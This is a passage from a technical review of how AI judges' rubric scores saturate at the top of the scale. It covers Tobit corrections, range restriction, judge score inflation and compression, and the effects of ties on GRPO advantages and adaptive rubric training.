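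The correction can also go wrong if the model doesn't match how the data arose. Sayers, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, simulated hip-replacement patients with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 48. Heavier patients started with lower scores, but weight had no effect on how much the surgery helped. In an ordinary analysis of the change in scores, heavier patients appeared to improve 1.1 points more for each step up in weight category, because they had more room below the ceiling. In a simple Tobit model of the same changes, they appeared to improve 0.72 points less. Tobit models that also included each patient's starting point and rate of change gave estimates close to the true value of zero, and the one fitted to three measurements per patient instead of two was the most accurate.

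A similar error could affect a comparison of two policies. If both improve by the same amount but one starts closer to the ceiling, the weaker one will seem to have improved more.

The recorded scores can't fully confirm that true scores follow a bell curve. In the earlier example, assuming a bell curve implies that responses with a score of 10 have an average true score of 11.2. If true scores above 10 were bunched just past the ceiling, the recorded data would be the same, but the real average would be lower than the Tobit estimate. Wang and Li acknowledge that the correction may be inaccurate when true scores aren't normally distributed. This matters in practice with best-of-n sampling, because keeping the best of several responses turns a bell curve into a skewed distribution.

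### When the ceiling is gradual

Rubric scores usually lack the sharp cutoff that the Tobit model assumes. Strong responses occasionally fail a criterion, so their scores come close to the maximum without always reaching it. Coe's reading test had this kind of soft ceiling. Only 6 of the 1,254 pupils got full marks, and a Tobit model would have corrected only those 6 scores and treated the others as accurate. But Coe had to simulate a test in which all 50 questions suited the lower half of the ability range to reproduce the skew in the scores. Pupils in the top quarter had at least a 78% chance of answering any question correctly.

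Item response theory handles this case better because it accounts for the difficulty of each question. When Coe used it to estimate the pupils' underlying ability, the distribution became more symmetrical, but gaps appeared at the top because the method moved neighboring high scores further apart and could not place any pupils between them.

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, studied gradual ceilings and floors more broadly. They simulated data from six kinds of distribution and compared common tests for differences between groups, though they did not test the Tobit model. No method did well in every case. Transforming the scores, for instance with a logarithm, worked well for several continuous scales if the transformation suited the scale. Rank-based tests, which use only the order of the scores, did best on data resembling a count of satisfied criteria.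 Trimmed t-tests, which discard the most extreme scores, did worst among the two-group tests because the tails held important information.

The most troubling result was that some methods gave stronger support to a wrong answer as the ceiling or floor effect grew. The spread of the scores shrank along with the difference between the groups, so the confidence interval narrowed around a value that was too small. A Bayesian t-test, which compares the evidence for and against a difference, increasingly favored the conclusion that the groups were equal. It is easy to make the same mistake with a saturated rubric, where small differences and small margins of error can look like proof that two policies are equally good. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend establishing how the scale behaves near its limits before choosing a test. For a rubric, that would mean estimating the difficulty of its criteria.

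### Two responses with full marks

Even a perfect correction of the average leaves responses with full marks tied. In the example with a maximum of 10, the Tobit model estimates that these responses have an average true score of 11.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.0. By this estimate, some of them are much better than others, but the model assigns 11.2 to each. A developer could replace each score of 10 with 11.2 before training. This would widen the gap between responses with full marks and the rest, but it would not prevent advantage collapse in a rollout group where every response has full marks.

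If every score in a group is at the ceiling, the model can't estimate even the group's average from those scores alone, because raising μ always makes the data more probable. Koedel and Betts had this problem with teachers whose students all had the maximum score, so they tested the correction on schools.

Below the maximum score, a more careful analysis of the verdicts can sometimes break a tie. Two responses that score 8 out of 10 may have satisfied different criteria, and weighting the criteria by their discrimination would give them different scores. But two responses that score 10 out of 10 have the same ten verdicts, so any calculation based on those verdicts alone must give both the same result.

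Other information about the responses can be used to rank those with tied top scores, but the ranking may not be good. If longer answers tend to score higher below the ceiling, a Tobit regression that includes length would estimate that the longer of two perfect answers is better. That may be right on average, but the algorithm would be rewarding length regardless of the two answers' merits. Koedel and Betts conclude that the most reasonable solution to a severe ceiling in a school test is to use a different test.

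### When good responses really are similar

A grader's agreement with human raters can also fall among top responses when there is no ceiling. If the responses differ less in quality, the same amount of grading error obscures more of the difference. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

The size of the effect follows from a simple model in which a grader's score equals quality plus random error of constant size. Let r be the correlation between score and quality over all responses, and let u be the standard deviation of quality among the top responses divided by that among all responses. The square of r is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. Among the top responses, the part from quality shrinks by a factor of u² and the part from error stays the same, so the correlation becomes

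$$r_{\text{top}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

If quality follows a bell curve, its standard deviation within the top tenth of responses is 0.41 times the overall figure. For a grader with a correlation of 0.80 over all responses, the formula then gives a correlation of 0.48 within the top tenth. The grader is exactly as precise as before, but its chance of putting two randomly picked responses in the right order falls from about 80% over all responses to about 65% within the top tenth.

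A fair test for a ceiling therefore compares pairs with the same true gap. The grader in this example gives the higher score to a response that is better by one standard deviation 83% of the time, whether both responses are poor or both are excellent. The ten-criterion rubric described earlier does have a ceiling, because the better of two responses one unit apart scores higher 85% of the time when they are at θ = 0 and θ = 1, but only 24% of the time when they are at θ = 2 and θ = 3.

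Published agreement figures rarely permit this comparison. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Mathur and colleagues in which automatic text-quality metrics correlated less well with human judgments among top systems, and also among systems of similar quality. The second finding suggests range restriction, since similar systems need not be near a ceiling. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated stories with sound and images, 73% of the human ratings for speech were 7 or 8. Speech also had the weakest agreement, among the human raters and between them and the AI judges. The bunched ratings alone don't show whether the speech samples were truly similar or the raters failed to use the rest of the scale.

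*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared AI judges' scores for 64 emotional-support conversations with participants' own ratings. Agreement was better in the upper half of the score range than in the lower half, so it does not always fall as scores rise. However, the sample is small, and the ranking was most reliable for scores from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, which is still below the top.

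Averaging several independent gradings reduces random error, so it helps when good responses are similar in quality. Four gradings per response would raise the correlation in the top tenth from 0.48 to 0.74. Averaging does little for responses that satisfy every criterion, because repeating the same verdicts leaves them tied.

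## Evidence that AI judges bunch good responses together

A ten-point scale separates good responses only if the judge keeps its top marks for the best of them, and many AI judges don't. Some give high marks to almost every response, while others grade strictly and score excellent work closer to the middle of the scale.

### High marks for almost everything

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) tested twelve judge models on 5,000 prompts from a public training dataset, each with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges scored each response separately, without seeing the other response or a reference answer, on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. On the ten-point scale, the preferred responses often scored above 8, but two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and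 8.

With so many high marks, the two responses often tied. The table shows how often a judge gave GPT-4's preferred response a higher, equal or lower mark than the other one.

| Judge | Scale | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
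| Average of all 12 | 1 to 5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 1 to 10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% |

Some of these ties may be fair, since two responses can be equally good. But even when InternLM2.5 did separate two responses, it agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more often than it disagreed. The pairs cover the whole range of quality, so the table doesn't show how often two excellent responses tie.

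GPT-5-mini, a newer judge, also bunches its scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), it marked 2,284 answers from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them a 5. Many were answers to mathematics and science questions, where a correct answer deserves full marks. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the average score was 97.4% of the maximum. GPT-5-mini had also written the answers, which may have made it more lenient.

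For *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected research-level mathematics problems with ten solutions each, one by an expert and nine by AI models, and checked all of them by hand. Four AI judges marked every solution from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged 64 marks per solution. Two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used most of the scale. Two from the Qwen3 family gave mostly marks near 10, even though half of the solutions to each problem were wrong. With these two judges, 53% of the wrong solutions scored above the average for their problem. This can happen when most marks are near the maximum and a few very low ones pull the average down.

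An AI judge's grades can also bunch together because the work being graded varies little in quality. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini Pro discriminated poorly when grading 246 articles from three leading information-systems journals. All of the articles had passed peer review at those journals, so their quality probably varied little. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Drori and Te'eni in which a language model's review scores were about 23% higher than human ones, which is better evidence of score inflation.

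### Strict judges that underrate the best work

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ratings from GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human ratings on samples from public benchmarks. Seven of the test sets used ordered levels, for instance to rate essays or chatbot replies. On six of the seven, all three judges gave lower ratings than humans on average, which is the opposite of inflation. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may follow conventions that the written rubrics leave out.

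A low average doesn't show how a judge scores the best work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined this by having twelve judges mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting data, but this breakdown by quality was exploratory.

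These figures overstate the compression. Part of the gap at the top comes from general strictness, because the judges averaged 88 points below the human scores across all essays. Another part comes from *regression to the mean*. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by human scores, which contain errors, so the top fifth includes some essays that the human graders overrated. An accurate judge would mark those lower, and would mark some underrated essays in the bottom fifth higher.

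A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two human graders' scores correlate at 0.7, which is within the range Sunkavalli found for trained raters of English essays. The human ENEM scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so if they follow a bell curve, the top fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations, or 252 points, above the mean. If other humans regraded these essays, the average would be only 70% as far above the mean. A perfectly accurate judge would therefore appear 76 points too harsh on the strongest fifth and 76 points too generous on the weakest. After subtracting this effect and the general strictness, about 50 points of compression remain at the top and about 75 at the bottom.

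Sunkavalli also ran a cleaner test on four sets of English essays, with each essay graded by two trained raters. The test sorted essays by the first rater's scores and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors are independent of the sorting and so can't create a false pattern. All eleven judges compressed the scores on two of the sets. A third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, which contained long narratives, the typical judge exaggerated the differences between essays. AI judges therefore do compress scores on some kinds of writing, but not on all.

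Inflation and compression both shrink the differences between top responses, but they have different effects. Suppose three responses deserve an 8, a 9 and a 10. An inflating judge might give all three a 10, which erases their order. A compressing judge that halves every difference might give 7, 7.5 and 8. GRPO turns these marks into the same advantages as the correct ones, and best-of-n sampling still picks the best response. Compression does harm when the judge has to round, because whole marks force two of these three responses to tie, or when random variation in the marks doesn't shrink along with the differences.

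### Misplaced thresholds and weak discrimination

A judge can fail to separate top responses because it gives its highest mark too easily, or because its marks depend only weakly on quality. In the graded response model, the first fault appears as a low threshold for the highest mark, and the second as a low value of the discrimination parameter, a.

A judge with a = 3 and a threshold for a 10 at θ = 0 gives a 10 to 99.8% of responses at θ = 2 and 99.99% at θ = 3, so responses at the two levels nearly always tie. If stricter instructions moved the threshold to 2.5, those figures would become 18% and 82%. A judge with a = 0.5 and a threshold already at 2.5 gives a 10 to 44% of responses at θ = 2 and 56% at θ = 3. Moving the threshold wouldn't help this judge, because its marks would remain almost as random.

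Fitting the model requires several scores for each response. Choi and colleagues obtained them by giving each of seven judges four versions of the same grading prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They then calculated the *marginal reliability*, the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not due to estimation error. Psychometricians usually want at least 0.7.

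Reliability depended heavily on the criterion. For summaries of news articles, it was between 0.81 and 0.94 for relevance, fluency and coherence. For chatbot replies, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 across judges for helpfulness, but was below 0.7 for every judge on coherence. The lowest values, 0.34 to 0.53, came from a yes-or-no question about whether a line of dialogue was understandable. Nearly all modern chatbot replies are coherent, so thresholds that most replies pass could explain the weak result for coherence. Weak discrimination would also lower reliability, and the reliability value alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

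Because some judges never use part of the scale, Choi and colleagues compared quality estimates across judges instead of the fitted thresholds and discriminations. In one comparison, they measured the gap in estimated quality between the responses with the highest mark and those with the lowest. For helpfulness, this gap was about 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide for the judges as for human annotators. They take this to mean that it takes a larger difference in quality to change a judge's mark than a human's. But the measure covers the whole scale, so a judge that reserves its lowest mark for terrible responses could get the same result even if it distinguishes well among good responses.

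Good marginal reliability can also hide a ceiling. The ten-criterion rubric described earlier would have a marginal reliability of about 0.75 on the starting model's responses, which is enough to pass. The rubric's imprecision at θ = 3 barely affects that figure, because few of the starting model's responses are that good. An analyst has to plot the information at each level of quality to find a ceiling.

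High reliability also doesn't show that a judge agrees with people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model that estimates each judge's strictness, each criterion's difficulty and each summary's quality. It fits the model to the marks that 17 small open-weight judges gave 1,600 summaries. The judges' reliability was 0.95, higher than the human raters' 0.86, but the judges' quality estimates correlated with the human raters' at only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the larger judges and the expert human raters, so part of the disagreement came from weak judges and non-expert raters.

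Choi and colleagues used nearly identical prompts, which can inflate reliability in a similar way. If a judge misreads a response the same way under all four prompts, the model counts that error as part of the response's quality.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

Before a judge prints a mark, it calculates a probability for each possible mark. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether these probabilities contain useful information that the printed mark loses. They asked the judge for a mark alone and then calculated the *probability-weighted score*:

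$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

Suppose an AI judge assigns a 55% probability to a score of 9 for each of two responses. It assigns the first a 40% probability of a 10 and a 5% probability of an 8, and the second a 5% probability of a 10 and a 40% probability of an 8. The probability-weighted average scores are 9.35 and 8.65, although the judge would usually print a 9 for both.

The weighted scores almost never tie, but breaking ties is useful only if the order is right. Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with ordinary marks on ten benchmarks of response pairs, breaking ties between ordinary marks at random. With weighted scores, average accuracy rose from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene 70B. Accuracy would have stayed about the same if the probabilities contained no extra information, so they seem to contain some that the marks lose, although part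 of the gain may come from removing the randomness of printed marks or from changes to the prompt.

The gain was larger in a test that resembles best-of-n sampling. For each of 1,000 prompts, Girrbach and colleagues collected responses from 22 models and compared each judge's ranking with GPT-5 mini's. Llama's rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.45 and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48. With Qwen3 14B, the method lowered the correlation from 0.40 to −0.15, which is worse than random. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, didn't follow the new prompt at all.

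For judges with unreliable probabilities, Girrbach and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations. A probe trained on labelled response pairs raised Qwen3 14B's rank correlation to 0.46, so the judge's activations contained information missing from its probabilities. But the probe also learns from the labels, so not all of the gain comes from the judge.

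Rounding a judge's probabilities to whole marks makes them less useful. Rao and Callison-Burch tested TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that give probabilities instead of written verdicts. They took either the most likely mark or the average mark, rounded to the nearest whole mark. The two methods also used slightly different questions. With Jev, averaging matched the human rating significantly more often on four of seven test sets and never significantly less often. With the Decider, averaging did better on two sets and worse on two.

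### Averaging repeated calls

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a mark, so the probability of each mark depends on that reasoning. A developer can instead run the judge several times and average the marks. If the judge's settings allow randomness, this average approaches the judge's expected mark as the number of runs grows. The probability-weighted score calculates the expected mark directly when a judge answers without reasoning.

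Son and colleagues could rank solutions with judges that gave mostly marks near 10 because they averaged the marks. Qwen3-235B gave a correct solution a higher average than an incorrect one 69% of the time, counting a tie as half. GPT-OSS-120B used much more of the scale but did so only 71% of the time. The bunching of marks near 10 may have mattered more for choosing a single best solution. Qwen3-235B's top-ranked solution was correct for 63% of problems, compared with 67% for GPT-OSS-120B and 72% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. These models also differ in other ways, so the bunching may not be the cause.

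Separating top responses can take many calls to the judge. Suppose a judge gives one response a 10 in 98% of calls and another a 10 in 95%, and gives each a 9 the rest of the time. After 8 calls, the averages tie 60% of the time, and the better response leads only 29% of the time. After 64 calls, the better response leads 75% of the time. Son and colleagues found that with 8 or more calls, the average typically differed from the 64-call average by no more than 5% of the scale. That is half a point on a ten-point scale, which is precise enough to tell a 6 from an 8 but far too coarse to separate these two responses, whose expected scores differ by 0.03.

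Averaging a judge's marks over several calls makes them more consistent but doesn't correct the judge's stable errors. In Sunkavalli's audit, random differences between calls had a variance of 1,877, and disagreements between judges about particular essays had a variance of 3,471. When one judge ranks essays, averaging can remove the variance between calls but not the variance from these disagreements. Even with three calls, the best judge beat the typical disagreement between two trained raters on only one of the four sets of English essays.

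Adding other judges would cancel only the errors they don't share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96% of the language-model judges' verdicts matched Jev's answer on the wrong ratings in which Jev was most confident. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched.

### Changing the numerical range

A wider scale can recover information when a judge detects differences that a narrower scale has too few scores to express. In Girrbach and colleagues' data, moving from a five-point to a ten-point scale reduced Llama 70B's ties by 15 percentage points. Its correct orderings rose by 11 points and its incorrect ones by 4, so the extra scores mostly helped. For InternLM2.5, correct and incorrect orderings both rose by about 18 points, as they would if ties were broken at random. Across all twelve judges, correct orderings rose by 9.4 points and incorrect ones by 8.2. Most of the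 apparent improvement in separation was therefore noise, although the shorter scale did conceal some differences that the stronger judges could detect.

Choi and colleagues also found that lengthening the scale soon stops improving reliability. When they replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, GPT-4o's reliability in rating the naturalness of dialogue rose from 0.57 to 0.95. A seven-point scale gave no further gain. For Llama 4 Maverick, reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.94 with five points, then fell to 0.81 with seven.

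Even a much wider scoring range does little to stop a judge from giving high scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced the range of 0 to 5 with 0 to 1,000, GPT-5-mini's average score on Arena-Hard fell only from 97.4% to 93.9% of the maximum. Unusual ranges changed the scores much more, because the judge gave certain numbers disproportionately often. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. A 7.0 on that scale is equivalent to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the responses appear worse even though most of them still tie.

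Large shifts in a judge's marks are a poor guide to how well it separates responses. When Kim and colleagues changed the marking scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, Llama 3.1 70B's rescaled marks changed by more than 10 points out of 100 for 94% of answers, compared with 16% for Qwen3 8B. Yet Llama ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time, compared with 84% for Qwen.

Rescaling marks after grading doesn't help rank responses either. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge's average strictness, which reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Correcting the spread of marks as well reduced the error to 154. But these corrections don't change how a judge ranks the essays, and essays with equal marks still tie.

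Kim and colleagues made GPT-5-mini's marks more consistent across scales by telling it to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent response, but this also produced more ties. The share of Arena-Hard answers whose rescaled marks differed by more than 10 points between the 6.2-to-7.2 and 0-to-5 scales fell from 97% to 72%. GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 24% of the answers, compared with 3% when the prompt only listed the permitted marks.

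## What happens to training when responses tie at the top

When every response in a group gets the same score, the group contributes nothing to training. If a scoring error then takes a point off one response, the error affects training as though it were a large difference in quality. Both effects occur because GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

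### Groups without a signal

Advantage collapse can happen at any score. The rewards from eight perfect responses change the policy no more than those from eight failures.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics training, where a checker gives each solution a 1 or a 0. Depending on the model, 28% to 45% of groups collapsed, while the usual loss and accuracy curves looked normal. Across 245 training configurations, the collapse rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The early collapse rate is therefore a useful warning sign, but this correlation doesn't prove that collapse caused the poor results, because the configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty. A small model facing hard problems would get every solution in some groups wrong and also finish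 with low accuracy.

With a right-or-wrong checker, the responses in a group tie when they are all wrong or all right. Training shifts these ties toward groups where the responses are all right. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, reports that after training, the groups with the least variation clustered where the average reward was close to 1.

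A group of tied responses can still change the policy if training includes a KL penalty. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six equal bins by reward variance. The rewards' contribution to the update grew with the variance, while the contribution from the KL penalty and a similar term stayed the same. When responses tie, the rewards therefore don't counter the penalty, and it pulls the policy back toward the starting model.

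He and colleagues add invented lower rewards to a collapsed group before calculating its mean and standard deviation. With one invented reward of 0.5 next to eight real scores of 1, each real response gets an advantage of +0.35. The method raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 percentage points. Giving all eight responses the same advantage is reasonable when a score of 1 means a correct solution, but with a saturated rubric it would reinforce the weakest response as much as the strongest. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines a similar method, which adds zeros to a group of correct answers. Adding more zeros gives the real responses larger advantages but did not improve performance.

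### One wrong verdict in a perfect group

In the earlier example, the judge wrongly took one point out of ten from one of eight perfect responses, and that response got an advantage of −2.65. The table shows what happens when the other seven score 1.0 and the eighth scores 0.9 or lower.

| Eighth response's score | Group mean | Standard deviation | Its advantage | Its advantage without the division |
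|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.033 | −2.65 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.165 | −2.65 | −0.44 |
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.331 | −2.65 | −0.88 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between scores. When one response out of G scores below the rest and the others tie, its advantage is always −√(G−1), which is −3.87 in a group of 16. The policy therefore moves away from a perfect response that lost one point by mistake as strongly as from a worthless one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the division leaves only the sign of the difference.

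Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in a model that recommends films, in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They tried rewarding each title by the share of people who had suggested it. When only one of the model's lists included a suggested title, that list got the same advantage whether one person out of 40 had named the title or all 40 had. One training run with this reward became unstable, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally when list length was controlled, so Li and colleagues treat this amplification of small reward differences as a worst case.

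By a rough calculation, false differences could arise in 64% of groups of eight perfect responses. This assumes that each verdict has an independent 1.27% chance of being wrong, the disagreement rate that Yazdani and colleagues found for their judge. All 80 verdicts in a group would then be right only 36% of the time. In more than half of the groups with a false difference, a single wrong verdict would produce the −2.65.

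This rate is illustrative, not measured. Only wrongful failures matter for perfect responses, and Yazdani and colleagues put those slightly higher, at 1.59%. Using that figure would raise the share of affected groups to 72%. But mistakes probably concentrate on ambiguous criteria. If they all fell on a quarter of the prompts, only about 25% of groups would be affected.

Each false difference also carries as much weight as a real one. He et al. show that the squared advantages in a group add up to roughly the group's size whenever the scores differ at all. Suppose every response is perfect on half of the 64 prompts in a training batch. At the 64% rate, about 20 of those 32 groups would show false differences. If the other 32 groups all had real differences, nearly 40% of the groups that influence the policy would contribute only noise.

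Random mistakes mostly slow training. If all eight responses are equally likely to lose the point, each has an expected advantage of zero, and the errors cancel over many groups. Systematic mistakes bias what the policy learns. For example, if a judge tends to overlook requirements that a response meets in an unusual way, unusual responses repeatedly get the advantage of −2.65, and the policy learns to write conventional ones.

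Yazdani and colleagues also tested how errors distort advantages in ordinary rollout groups, not only perfect ones. They flipped some verdicts on 30% of the criteria and compared the new advantages with the originals, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two sets point in the same direction. At a corruption level of 0.10, the similarity for a plain count of satisfied criteria fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the dataset.

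### Training without the division

Some developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the key difference between GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO. Without the division, the response that wrongly lost a point gets an advantage of −0.09 instead of −2.65, and only a response scoring near zero gets a large negative advantage. Weng, Hu and colleagues also skipped the division when they trained models on writing and instruction following (*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, 2026).

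The best evidence for dropping the division comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model, with and without the division. Dropping it raised the policy's win rate from 57% to 61% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and from 61% to 68% on a set of creative-writing prompts. An AI judge decided the wins, and the error ranges for creative writing overlap slightly. In mathematics, where the checker made no random errors, the division made little difference.

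The paper's explanation is that each score is the sum of true quality f and random error ε. The division sets the total variance to 1, so the share that reflects quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

As with range restriction, this share falls when responses become more alike in quality, but the update stays as large as before.

The division has advantages too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that it makes training more stable by reducing the influence of prompts with widely spread scores. It also preserves real differences at the top. Without it, if the response that scored 0.9 really is worse than the others, its advantage of −0.09 barely discourages the policy from writing more like it. Neither version of the algorithm distinguishes a real gap of 0.1 from a false one, so both kinds get full weight with the division and very little without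 it.

### Accurate graders that teach slowly

According to Razin and colleagues' theorem described earlier, training without the division is slow when reward variance is low, even if the grader is perfectly accurate. When the rewards of likely responses are nearly equal, a small change to the policy barely changes the expected reward, so the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues also prove that low variance limits how fast the gradient can grow once training starts.

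A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training is arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate grader but fast with another grader that orders almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate grader works because it gives one good response a far higher reward than all the others, so the policy soon learns to produce that response. The proof assumes exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. It also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each complete response separately, which isn't true of a real language model.

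Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a real model, Pythia-2.8B. They used a strong reward model as the true reward and made a compressed copy that ranked every response identically but gave them closer scores. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ordered 59% to 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly. The compressed copy had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary models, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models.

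Across these graders, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures come from only a handful of graders, one of which was designed to be an extreme case. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where true reward stopped improving sooner with the less accurate graders and could eventually fall.

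Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the grader, so the same grader can train one policy quickly and another slowly. Learning can also slow within a single training run, as the policy improves and more criteria become saturated.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to GRPO when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, because the division cancels any uniform shrinking of the reward gaps. Near-ties then make training noisy instead of slow. Exact ties stop training with or without the division.

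Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, because it keeps the top response whether it leads by 0.001 or by 1. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate grader is always optimal for this method. The mistake in the example above also does no harm here, because if one of eight perfect responses wrongly loses a point, best-of-n picks one of the other seven.

### Changing the rubric when scores saturate

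Another approach is to rewrite the rubric when it stops separating responses. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, a system that determines during training when to rewrite the rubric. RACE builds on EvoLM, in which a single model alternates between learning to write responses and learning to write rubrics, switching every 50 training steps. A small fixed judge, Qwen3-1.7B, uses the rubric to give each response one overall score.

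Before building RACE, they tracked how often groups collapsed under EvoLM's fixed schedule, using the same 100 prompts each time. The share of collapsed groups was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% at steps 400 to 800, and 44% at step 1,000. Average performance on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training. The jump to 44% rests on one checkpoint, and with 100 prompts each share has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points. The share of correctly formatted rubrics also fell from 95% to 82% between the last two checkpoints, which may have contributed to the jump.

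Scores can tie because the responses are alike or because the rubric misses the differences between them. RACE tries to tell these cases apart. It checks whether a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 or less, or whether at least 70% of the response pairs are tied. If neither is true, the policy trains on the group as usual. Otherwise, RACE measures how much the responses differ in wording and meaning. It compares meaning using a language model that represents texts as vectors. If the responses differ little in both, RACE discards the group. If they are varied, it treats the rubric as having failed, keeps the group out of policy training and saves two of its responses for rubric training.

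These rules initially guard against the single wrong verdict. A group with seven equal scores and one lower score has 21 tied pairs out of 28, or 75%, so the policy doesn't train on it. But RACE adjusts its thresholds to exclude about 20% of groups, and exact ties alone made up 24.5%, so the tie threshold should rise. With the published settings, it should pass 75% within about 125 of the 500 policy updates, and groups with a single low score could then return to training.

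RACE switches from policy training to rubric training when a running average shows that at least 40% of groups have high scores with little variation. It switches back when the rubrics stop improving. Both thresholds adapt toward target phase lengths of 25 steps for policy training and 12 for rubric training. The average policy phase shrank from 27 steps in the first half of training to 21 in the second, so scores saturated faster as the policy improved.

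### Results and ablations

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. EvoLM averaged 71.3, and a policy trained with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0. RACE beat EvoLM on all eight benchmarks, although the margin on school mathematics was only 0.1 points. The table also includes results for versions of the system from which Chen and colleagues removed parts. RewardBench 2 tests whether the rubrics help the judge recognize better responses.

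| Version | Average on eight benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Policy trains on every group | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| Only exact ties excluded | 70.9 | 45.1 |
| Rubrics train on uniformly sampled data | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed 50-step phases | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Thresholds stay fixed | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| EvoLM | 71.3 | 46.0 |

Excluding only exact ties worked about as well as excluding nothing, which makes sense because the advantages in tied groups are already zero. Any benefit from excluding groups from policy training therefore probably comes from excluding near-ties, where the division amplifies small differences.

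The size of the improvement is uncertain. Modestly shortening the target phases reduced the average to 71.4, about the same as EvoLM's, and so did modestly lowering the target for excluded groups. With the lower target, one reasoning benchmark, BBH, fell from 72.3 to 63.8, which accounted for two thirds of the drop in the average. When a single benchmark moves that much, a lead of 1.7 points in the average is weak evidence. Most of these benchmarks also have checkable answers, so they don't show whether RACE helps a policy write better open-ended responses.

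RACE stopped collapse from increasing but did not eliminate it. The collapse rate was 24.2% near the start of training and 22.4% at the end. In 95.5% of the collapsed groups, every response scored at least 0.8. Groups with such high scores were common overall, but about 31% of them collapsed, compared with 4.5% of other groups.

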